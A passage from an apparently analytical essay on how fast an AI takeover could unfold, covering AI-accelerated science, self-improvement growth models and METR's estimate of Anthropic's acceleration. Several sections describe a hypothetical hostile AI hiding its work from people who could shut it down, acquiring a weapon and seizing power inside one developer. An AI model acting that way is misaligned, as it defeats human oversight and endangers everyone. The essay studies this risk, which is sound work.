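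Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. In theory, each bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by their probability, so twenty well-chosen bits could single out one hypothesis in a million. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, perhaps not as the leading theory, but as "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

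*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist, replies that most of the bits in a video are worthless for this purpose. After twenty frames of a falling apple, the twenty-first adds almost nothing. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than a gentle breeze. In the video they fall side by side at the same rate, so a viewer has no reason to think that masses attract. To measure that attraction, Henry Cavendish needed a ball weighing about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out draughts. The physicist also invites readers to try deducing relativity from two pictures, one of an apple and one of grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made with software that contains no law of gravitation.

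Some commenters defended Yudkowsky. One suggested that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory when both are written as equations, so a superintelligence could reasonably keep both in mind. Another defence is that he claimed only that the AI would consider the theory, not that it would know the theory was true. But a takeover would require more than considering it, because someone building a weapon has to know which theory is right. Even in the story, it takes new data to eliminate the second theory, and humanity learns the outer world's physics from the beings' own experiments.

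The online supplement has a better example from Einstein's career. Astronomers first tested general relativity on new data during the eclipse of 1919, more than three years after he completed it, by measuring how the sun bent starlight. If Anyone Builds It argues that the wait held up no real progress, because careful thinkers could already see that the theory was right from how it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. This is a fair point about the value of old data, but astronomers had needed many years of precise observations to find the oddity.

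As the physicist acknowledges in the post, a real AI would start with the published record of human science, not with a video of an apple. It would almost certainly notice things that people have missed. How much laboratory work this would save depends on what the record contains, which varies greatly between fields.

### Amodei's middle position

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a position between Kelly's and Yudkowsky's in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay about the benefits of AI. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He rejects the idea that it would transform the world in seconds or days, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", but also the idea that it would add very little.

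He proposes that we ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", a phrase adapted from economics. An air force with too few planes gains little by hiring more pilots. In the same way, some tasks would benefit a great deal from more intelligence, while others are short of something else. He lists five things that might be in short supply or stand in the way:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, machinery and people all take time to respond, and many experiments have to be done in sequence.
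- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are so unpredictable that even a very powerful AI could forecast them only slightly further ahead than we can.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, clinical trial rules and people's habits slow down technologies that already work.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

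Most of these limits would loosen over time. An AI could develop a test on cultured cells to replace one on live animals, or speed up the building of a larger particle accelerator. Amodei therefore expects the limits to matter most at first, with the AI finding more and more ways around them.

He estimates that biology would advance about ten times faster, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. He thinks perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. These discoveries also often come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

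Amodei says himself that this is an informed guess. He is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. The two views are compatible because many projects can run side by side, but each still has to go through several rounds of experiments. Extra researchers therefore let more projects finish without making any of them finish much sooner. His doubt about the single year is more relevant to the takeover scenario, because an AI planning a takeover needs one new weapon soon, and a thousand parallel advances in medicine would not help it much.

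However, one of Amodei's five limits would be weaker for a hostile AI. He assumes that a well-behaved AI would not break laws or harm people to get results faster. A hostile AI would be willing to do both, and it would not need clinical trials to show that a weapon was safe. It would still have to hide its work from people who could shut it down, which could slow it down as much as any regulator could.

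*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) tries to derive Amodei's tenfold figure from Amdahl's law. It assumes that 90% of scientific labour is routine and the other 10% is insights that must come one after another. This reverses Kelly's picture, because AI speeds up the laboratory work and ideas are the slow part. But tenfold is the ceiling, which would be reached only if the routine work took no time at all. The tenfold speed-up of routine work that the paper considers plausible gives an overall factor of 5.3, or about 19 years for a century of progress. The assumption that AI cannot speed up insight is also hard to reconcile with what happened in mathematics in the same year.

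### Mathematics and proteins

In mathematics, almost all the work is thinking, so *p* is close to 100%. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes how quickly such a field can move. According to the paper, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 372 families of results in October 2026. An internal model had produced them after receiving about 4,000 open problems, and an average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI had used as many as 10,000 AI agents for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

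Another example is the degree–diameter problem, which is to find the largest possible network in which each point has a limited number of connections and can reach every other point in a limited number of steps. A public table lists the largest known network for 126 versions of the problem. Its log shows 192 new records in 2026, up to 7 October, covering 80 of the 126 versions. DeBardeleben notes that the log is incomplete for earlier years and does not prove that AI caused the increase, but the timing is consistent with that explanation.

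These results show that *s* can be very large, even for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. They do not show that thinking can replace experiments, because proofs, even about the equations of fluid flow, don't require experiments. DeBardeleben expects that as reasoning becomes easy to obtain, the scarce resources in science will be instrument time, physical materials and well-supported conclusions. AI can help analyse measurements, but only after someone has made them. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise predicts that formal and theoretical fields will speed up first, and that others will follow as they find faster ways to check results.

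AlphaFold is better evidence for proponents, because it did replace experiments. Google DeepMind's system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, often in minutes. Finding a shape in the laboratory could take months or years. For this one task, *p* went from close to zero to close to 100%. The AI in the Singularity Institute's essay solved much the same problem in a few hours, which amused Kelly.

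But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 known structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that experimenters had been filling since 1971. Kelly was right that the data had to come from experiments, but he did not allow for how much researchers could infer from it. They can now predict the shapes of millions of proteins that nobody has examined in a laboratory. An AI can therefore answer a question without new experiments if people have already done enough similar ones and recorded the results in a consistent form.

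Few fields have an archive like that. Hebenstreit and colleagues mention that published papers often leave out failed experiments and details of how researchers did the work. Amodei calls AlphaFold a proof of principle, though "with a narrow tool in a narrow domain". Researchers who know a protein's shape also still have much to find out, such as whether a drug that binds to it will make a patient better or sicker.

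### Laboratories run by AI

In other fields, an AI has to produce its own data. Self-driving laboratories combine robots with software that chooses the experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes their basic cycle. The software uses its current model to choose an experiment and writes instructions for the robots to carry out. It then analyses the results, updates the model and chooses again. Mistakes can do more harm than in mathematics, because a wrong command can damage equipment or waste scarce materials.

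The table shows how much time some of these laboratories and related projects have saved. The catalyst result comes from *The convergent laboratory* (2026), and the others from the literature review by Hebenstreit and colleagues.

| Task | Conventional time | Time with AI or robots | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a record-breaking catalyst for making propylene | 60 weeks (estimate) | 5 weeks | 12 |
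| Running 688 chemistry experiments | About 344 days (estimate) | 8 days | About 40 |
| Making a set of 20 compounds | 120 hours | 72 hours | 1.7 |
| Engineering a protein | 6–12 months | 6 months | 1–2 |
| Getting from discovery to a candidate drug for lung fibrosis | 5–6 years | 18 months | More than 3 |

The two largest figures rely on estimates of how long people would have taken. In the catalyst project, chemists also added their own knowledge of the reaction to the AI's model by hand, so the twelvefold gain came from both the chemists and the AI.

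The system ran the 688 experiments 16 at a time, which makes 43 batches in eight days. If the batches ran one after another, each took about four and a half hours, roughly the half-day a chemist would spend on a single experiment. The chemistry itself was therefore hardly any faster, and much of the gain came from doing many experiments at once and working through the night. This is very useful for searching a long list of candidates, but much less so when each step depends on the one before.

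The protein project shows how ordinary delays slow research. It took six months, including time spent waiting for deliveries. The researchers thought better planning could have cut this to two months, and that continuous operation might cut it to one or two weeks. An AI that controlled its own supply chain could perhaps get closer to one or two weeks, but it would first have to acquire that supply chain.

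A laboratory can also produce results faster than people can confirm them. A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory at Berkeley, made 36 target compounds in a 17-day run, according to *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026). That is about two a day, with very little human help. But *Nature* later published a correction to the laboratory's best-known paper, and *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) advises against describing the work as a settled discovery of 43 new materials.

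Some of the savings come from choosing experiments well. Researchers measure this with an "acceleration factor". *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare how many experiments an algorithm and a reference strategy need to reach the same goal. The factor is the nearest thing to a measurement of how much laboratory work better thinking saves, but it covers only searches through a known range of possibilities, such as mixtures of given ingredients. DeBardeleben similarly says that self-driving laboratories help most where samples and procedures can be standardised, and least where a field depends on unique observations or very large facilities.

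Hebenstreit and colleagues combine these effects in a model of a three-year biomedical project, with 24 months of thinking, 9 months of laboratory work that robots could speed up and 3 months of biological processes that nobody can speed up. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster and changes nothing else, the project takes about 12 months, a threefold speed-up. If robots also make the laboratory work 25 times faster, it takes 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up. The biological processes would then take up 83% of the project, compared with 8% originally. Even if everything else were instantaneous, the speed-up could not exceed twelvefold.

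The factors of 100 and 25 come from the higher results in the literature, most of them for single tasks under favourable conditions. Seven of the eight researchers thought the model overstated how quickly an AI could come up with hypotheses, and seven of the eight thought the assumed speed-up for carrying out experiments was too high. All seven who gave an opinion on experiment design thought the same about that speed-up. The researchers knew their own fields well but were not AI specialists, and they answered before the AI advances of 2026. Their doubts about robots and living tissue have held up better than their doubts about hypotheses.

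### What a tenfold speed-up would allow

Amodei's estimate and the biomedical model both give a factor of about ten, though they start from different assumptions. The figure is rough and applies to one field, but it is useful for comparing versions of the takeover scenario.

Kelly's objection is strong against Yudkowsky's 2008 version, which allows only weeks. At ten times the normal pace, an AI would do 40 weeks of laboratory research in a month. That is very little time to develop a new industry from scratch, such as the molecular nanotechnology Yudkowsky had in mind. The AI would have to cut the number of experiments far more than any self-driving laboratory has so far, or find nearly everything it needs in the existing literature.

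This objection is much weaker against *AI 2027*, in which the AI waits more than two years before it strikes. At the same tenfold pace, it would do the equivalent of more than twenty years of ordinary research in that time, with a government's open support. An AI might also choose a weapon that people have already developed, in which case most of the experiments would already be done.

Kelly's examples of slow experiments involved cells, human bodies and particle colliders. An AI improving its own design uses none of these. Its experiments are tests of new AI systems, which run on computer chips, and how long they take depends on how much computing power the AI has.

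## How fast could AI improve itself?

Whether an AI that works on its own design improves faster and faster depends on how much each improvement adds to its research ability and how much harder the next one is to find. Critics who doubt the scenario's speed on technical grounds expect the growing difficulty to outweigh the gains in ability, or expect a shortage of something else, most likely computing power, to slow the process.

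### When growth accelerates and when it fades

Economists have an equation for progress in research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a version of it to AI (the sign ^ means "to the power of"):

yearly improvement in *A* = θ × *A*^φ × *E*^λ

- *A* is the quality of a company's algorithms. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI.
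- *E* is research effort.
- φ describes how the difficulty of finding ideas changes. If it is below 1, each doubling of *A* takes more effort than the last.
- λ is at most 1, and allows for wasted effort when many researchers work at once and duplicate one another's work.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

As long as people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI can replace them, the company can run more AI researchers whenever *A* rises, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. Yearly improvement is then proportional to *A*^(φ + λ), so each doubling of *A* takes less time than the last if φ + λ is more than 1, and more time if it is less than 1. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take a year.

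| φ + λ | Months for each of the first five doublings | Time to a 32-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 11 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 2.8 years |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | 1.9 years |

In the first row, progress slows but never stops. In the second, it is exponential. In the last two, it accelerates until the equation reaches infinity, after 41 months in one case and 24 in the other. Real progress can't become infinite, so the equation must stop holding at some earlier point, but it doesn't show when.

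Progress can accelerate and still be slow. Even in the last row, the first doubling takes a year, because the equation only determines how long each doubling takes relative to the one before. For the whole process to take weeks, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 version, the first doubling would have to take days.

The equation also measures efficiency rather than intelligence. A 32-fold improvement means the same chips can run 32 times as many AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu point out that concluding the AIs would also get smarter requires the further assumption that intelligence keeps rising with the effective computing power used in training.

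They cite a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who found it possible that φ + λ is above 1 but called the evidence imperfect and mixed.

### Are the growth assumptions justified?

Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that evidence of that quality falls far short. He sets aside whether general intelligence is a coherent idea and whether AI can reach the human level, and asks only why anyone should expect accelerating growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that showing this growth is physically possible is not enough.

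Thorstad then gives four more specific reasons for doubt. The first is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The research effort needed to keep up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He argues that better researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from whoever works on them.

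That is true, but the equation already allows for it. Growth can accelerate with φ well below 1 if the number of AI researchers rises quickly enough to compensate, and Thorstad acknowledges that many models of an intelligence explosion include diminishing returns. His own example counts against him here. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, which is only about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of transistor counts, and growth accelerates when that figure is above one. If chips had been able to design their successors unaided, with effort rising in line with transistor counts, the process would have sped up. They could not, and chip research also needs factories, materials and energy, which Thorstad covers in his next two reasons, bottlenecks and physical limits. Mining, building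 plants and generating power would not all become thousands of times more efficient overnight, and a delay in even one of them may hold up the whole loop.

The last reason is that performance grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is a good argument against inferring intelligence from hardware growth. The chess and Go figures are weaker evidence, because a linear rise in ratings means exponential growth in the odds of winning.

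Thorstad's strongest objections are to arguments that proponents had published. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that a more intelligent designer builds a proportionately more intelligent machine, citing the difference between Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, and an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines, since Turing surely had contemporaries who were cleverer but designed no computers.

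Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* makes an AI's rate of improvement equal to the design effort applied to it divided by "recalcitrance", which is how hard the AI is to improve. If effort rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential, as in the second row of the table. Bostrom got an explosion by supposing that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, as in the last row. In his version, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

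Bostrom supposed this because capacity had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad shows that both claims are wrong. Capacity in Bostrom's sense came from hardware and software and is not the same as intelligence, and the effort was far from constant. Once these errors are corrected, the history shows that the problem was getting harder.

So there was little evidence for accelerating growth when Bostrom described it, but that is far from showing that it will not happen. Thorstad also argues against a gain of several orders of magnitude, and an AI might seize control after a much smaller one. He acknowledges this but replies that anyone who gives up the claim of an intelligence explosion has to work harder to show that a less extreme AI could defeat everyone else.

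### Chollet's bottlenecks and Yudkowsky's answer

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google and best known for the programming library Keras, went further than Thorstad in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Thorstad asks for evidence, but Chollet thought there was already enough historical evidence to reject the idea. He wrote that we are surrounded by systems that improve themselves and that none of them explodes. When one part of a system gets better, he argued, another part becomes the bottleneck, so the improvement levels off or continues at a steady pace.

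Chollet's main example was science. Each discovery provides tools and knowledge for the next, so science is a self-improving system, and the number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially. Yet he thought progress had been roughly linear, because the easy discoveries come first, researchers spend more of their time keeping up with one another as their numbers grow, and each generation has to study for longer before it can contribute. He also held that a mind can do only as much as its surroundings allow. In his view, most of what we call human intelligence is in books, tools and institutions, so a better brain would achieve little on its own.

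Yudkowsky published a long reply the same year. One of his main points was that this reasoning would also rule out the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees have surroundings too, and a better brain let humans do far more with them. Chollet could answer that the brain was not the only cause, and that culture took hundreds of thousands of years to build up.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) had already addressed the historical evidence. Its central question is the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking you get back when you put more thinking into making better thinkers. Yudkowsky argued that human science is poor evidence about this because the scientists' own brains did not improve. The people who kept Moore's law going in 2010 had brains no faster than those of their predecessors in 1970. If they had been running on their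 own chips, they would have been working far faster by 2010, and the curve would have looked quite different.

He also pointed out that our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, and that natural selection kept favouring larger brains even though they use a lot of energy and make childbirth more dangerous. He argued that the growth should have stopped earlier if extra brainpower had quickly become less useful.

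The point about unimproved scientists considerably weakens Chollet's main example against an explosion, but it isn't evidence for one. The evolutionary argument shows that bigger brains kept being worth having, but not that each improvement made the next easier to design, since hominids didn't design their own brains. Yudkowsky recognised that answering the question required numbers. He proposed that each side write down its assumptions about returns as formal curves and say which ones history had ruled out.

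### Weak links

Economists have since tried to do something like this, starting from a worry close to Chollet's. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in a 2019 paper on AI and growth that production resembles a chain, in which the weakest link matters most. Farming became vastly more productive over two centuries, but as a result people spent less of their money on food, and the rest of the economy did not grow any faster. In Thorstad's account of their argument, the slowest part of an algorithm likewise limits how fast the whole can run.

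Computing power could limit the speed of AI research. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and an AI doesn't get more chips by making itself more efficient. How serious this limit is depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which is economists' measure of how easily one input can replace another. Kwa (2026), of METR, gives the examples of left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless, and of butter and margarine, where either will do. Clever researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing their experiments well or running them on small models, but they may eventually have to test an idea at full size.

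The table shows how much research effort rises when the number of researchers (or AIs doing their work) multiplies and the chips stay the same. It assumes the two inputs matter equally to begin with.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (left and right shoes) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
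| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | None |

The second row matches the speed-up formula for a project that is half thinking and half waiting, because that formula is the special case where σ is 0.5.

If the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits how much research extra labor can produce. Whitfill and Wu show that growth can then accelerate without end only if φ is greater than 1, meaning that each improvement makes the next proportional one easier to find. They think this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then eventually set off an explosion too. If the elasticity is above 1, the shortage of chips stops mattering in the long run, and the condition is the earlier one, that φ + λ be more than 1. At exactly 1, the condition is stricter than that, because part of each discovery is attributed to computing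 power.

These conditions concern endless growth, which a takeover doesn't require. With an elasticity of 0.8, there is no true explosion, but research effort could still rise up to sixteenfold on the same chips. At 0.5, it could at most double. A critic who wants to rule out a dangerous acceleration therefore has to argue that the elasticity is well below 1.

### Opposite answers from the same data

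Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate is the percentage by which computing per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of computing. A larger rise implies that companies can more easily substitute computing for researchers.

The study used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Employee numbers came from PitchBook, a business database, and the amounts of computing used in training came from Epoch AI. Wages came from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. The price of computing was the cost of renting chips. No figures were available for how much computing went to research, so the study assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much on research computing as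 on training, the ratio a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024.

The result was 2.58, which implies that computing power and researchers are excellent substitutes. In a second version, researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, rather than computing power as such, and the result was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that the two inputs are needed in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

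The two answers conflict because calculations became much cheaper relative to wages, while full-size experiments became more expensive. As computing got cheaper, companies used far more of it per employee, as we would expect if it were replacing people. But the largest models grew even faster than computing prices fell, so the price of an experiment at that size rose faster than wages. Companies still paid for these experiments, as they would if they could not do without them.

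Neither figure deserves much weight. The second version assumes that research computing is always a third of training computing, so effectively the same series appears on both sides of the equation. That assumption also implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The first version uses better data, but its estimate should not have changed so much when they took model size into account. It is also less stable than it looks, falling to 1.49 when the data are restricted to 2020 and later, and to 0.89 when the price of computing is calculated differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 implies a ceiling and the higher estimates do not.

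The paper does narrow the question to whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or whether some discoveries show up only at full size. An AI that was better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones would in effect have more experiments to work with, so the bottleneck would ease as the AI improved.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR investigated more directly by going into Anthropic to see whether the company was speeding up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent over eleven weeks there, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use.

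METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and said it would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 that combined score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

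METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident the acceleration was not explained by faster growth in the computing power used for training, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says at the start that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping its competitors. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The removed parts include METR's reasons for crediting AI and its analysis of particular bottlenecks, the two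 things critics of an intelligence explosion would most like to see.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, with the release of Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. That reading no longer fits when the company's unreleased models are included. The result did not surprise Mowshowitz, but it surprised others. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

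The proponents who wrote *AI 2027* were also surprised. In their scenario, AI speeds up AI research by a growing factor during 2026 and 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that METR's figures imply a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times, which puts actual progress five months ahead of the scenario.

AI progress can speed up without a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence in April that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like this can raise the pace once without raising it again. METR itself thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025.

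### What a doubling implies

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied the amount of research work by much more than two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra is at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. A model's capabilities depend on better algorithms and on the computing used to train it. If training computing is growing no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for the total to double.
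2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers and experiments. If the two matter about equally and the elasticity is 1, effort rises only with the square root of labour, so the researchers must be doing four to nine times as much.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the necessary increase may be about tenfold.

She notes that Anthropic's staff say informally that AI makes them about twelve times as productive. But people are bad at judging this. In an earlier METR experiment, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

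Kwa had estimated a much lower figure in July from the growth in code output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day as in earlier years, but says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helped with nothing else. If the elasticity of substitution between code and their other work is 1, eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The result hardly depends on the elasticity. If code and other work were strict complements, researchers would have moved their time away from coding, and the output of code could not have risen eightfold.

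Kwa's best guess was about 2.5, since AI may write wordier code or code that nobody much needs. He then used Greenblatt's formula, in which labour counts for 55% of research progress and computing for 45%. By this formula, a 2.8-fold gain for researchers becomes a 1.8-fold gain for the company, and doubling the company's pace would require a researchers' gain of about 3.5-fold.

Two people at the same organisation, looking at the same company a few months apart, estimated that its research labour had increased by factors of about 2.5 and about 10. Some of the gap reflects real progress between July and November, and some comes from different assumptions. Critics can also use both calculations to support their case. If Cotra is right, Anthropic gets the equivalent of ten days of research labour every day, but this has only doubled its pace. The weak-links argument predicts diminishing returns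 of this kind. Proponents can reply that the tenfold increase came from a modest improvement in the models, and that the next improvement may bring another such increase.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates these questions more clearly than anyone else. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, divides the feedback loop into three links:

- **From better AI to more research labour.** This looks much stronger than he had thought, because about two years' worth of ordinary progress on the index produced a very large increase in labour.
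- **From more labour to more research effort.** This is where a shortage of computing would show. Progress doubled while training computing grew no faster than before, which counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour hardly helps at all. It does not test the view that chips will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
- **From more effort to better AI.** This looks a little stronger than he had thought.

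He also says that some algorithms may be useful only in much larger models, in which case progress would have to wait for larger training runs. Overall, he finds an intelligence explosion more likely than before but far from inevitable, and says that "it could still go either way."

This seems about right. In terms of the growth equation, METR has found that *E* rose sharply when AI began contributing to the research. That would happen even if φ + λ were below 1, because adding a new kind of worker gives a company a boost whatever happens later. To match the accelerating rows of the table rather than the fading one, the pace would have to keep rising, from twice the old rate to three times and then five, without a matching increase in chips. One year at about double the old rate is too short to tell whether it will.

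The result refutes the claim that self-improvement is only a figure of speech. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Google DeepMind's different result

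In October, a few weeks before METR published its assessment, the news site Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI was writing most of the laboratory's production code. Google's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment by the organisation.

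In an interview at the end of November, by contrast, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Something may have changed in six weeks, but both statements can also be true. The article describes self-improvement as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI can do a great deal of that without speeding up overall progress if each advance has become harder to make and the help only offsets the added difficulty. Moore's law similarly needed more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of doubling. An interview is also weaker evidence than a measurement.

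The comparison with Anthropic is harder to interpret because each company uses its own index, and Google assessed itself while outsiders assessed Anthropic. Taken at face value, though, Google's result means that having AI write most of the code does not automatically speed up a laboratory. Chollet would have expected this. Once code became easier to produce, another part of the work limited the laboratory's progress.

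### Do institutions set the pace?

Some economists and computer scientists accept that AI could progress rapidly in the laboratory but still expect slow change outside it. The economist Tyler Cowen told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in January 2025 that AI might add about half a percentage point to annual economic growth. He argued that as intelligence gets cheaper, other things increasingly limit growth, including regulation, energy, and people's reluctance to change how they work. Government, health care, education and charities make up a large part of the economy, and all of them are slow to adopt new technology.

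Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, worked this out in more detail in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing a method from turning it into products, and both from the much slower process of people and organisations learning to use those products well. In their best-known example, factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around electric power and retrained their workers. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because users need evidence that a system is safe, and that evidence takes time to collect.

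In November 2026 they returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. By then they called AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They took seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, without assuming that this would lead to superintelligence. They still argued that human and organisational change would shape the pace of AI's effects more than capability would. METR's finding does not settle the matter, because a takeover is a very open-ended task and, as Lorica notes, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complex real-world work.

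The usual reply is that an AI could seize power without being widely adopted. Hospitals may take twenty years to change their procedures, but an AI trying to disable its opponents would not need hospitals to use it. It would need its own developer to use it, and AI companies start using their new models immediately. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen inside one company while the rest of the economy changed little, with no warning in the growth statistics.

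This answers Cowen on self-improvement, because his half a percentage point is a forecast about the whole economy. It is less convincing about what comes afterwards. In *AI 2027*, the AI gets its power by being adopted, which would happen at the speed of officials, managers and factory workers. The story allows a little over two years for this, whereas the owners of those steam-driven factories took decades. An AI that attacked without waiting to be adopted would avoid the delay, but it could use only what it could reach from inside a data centre.

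## Do the forecasts mistake an S-curve for an exponential?

Forecasts of superintelligence often take some measure of AI that has grown exponentially and extend the trend by a few years. Critics object that exponential growth never lasts. They say it usually turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which slows after an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling, so the trend may be about to slow. This objection applies to the scenario's speed, but not to whether one AI could leave its rivals behind or what it could do to people who resisted.

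### Exponentialism

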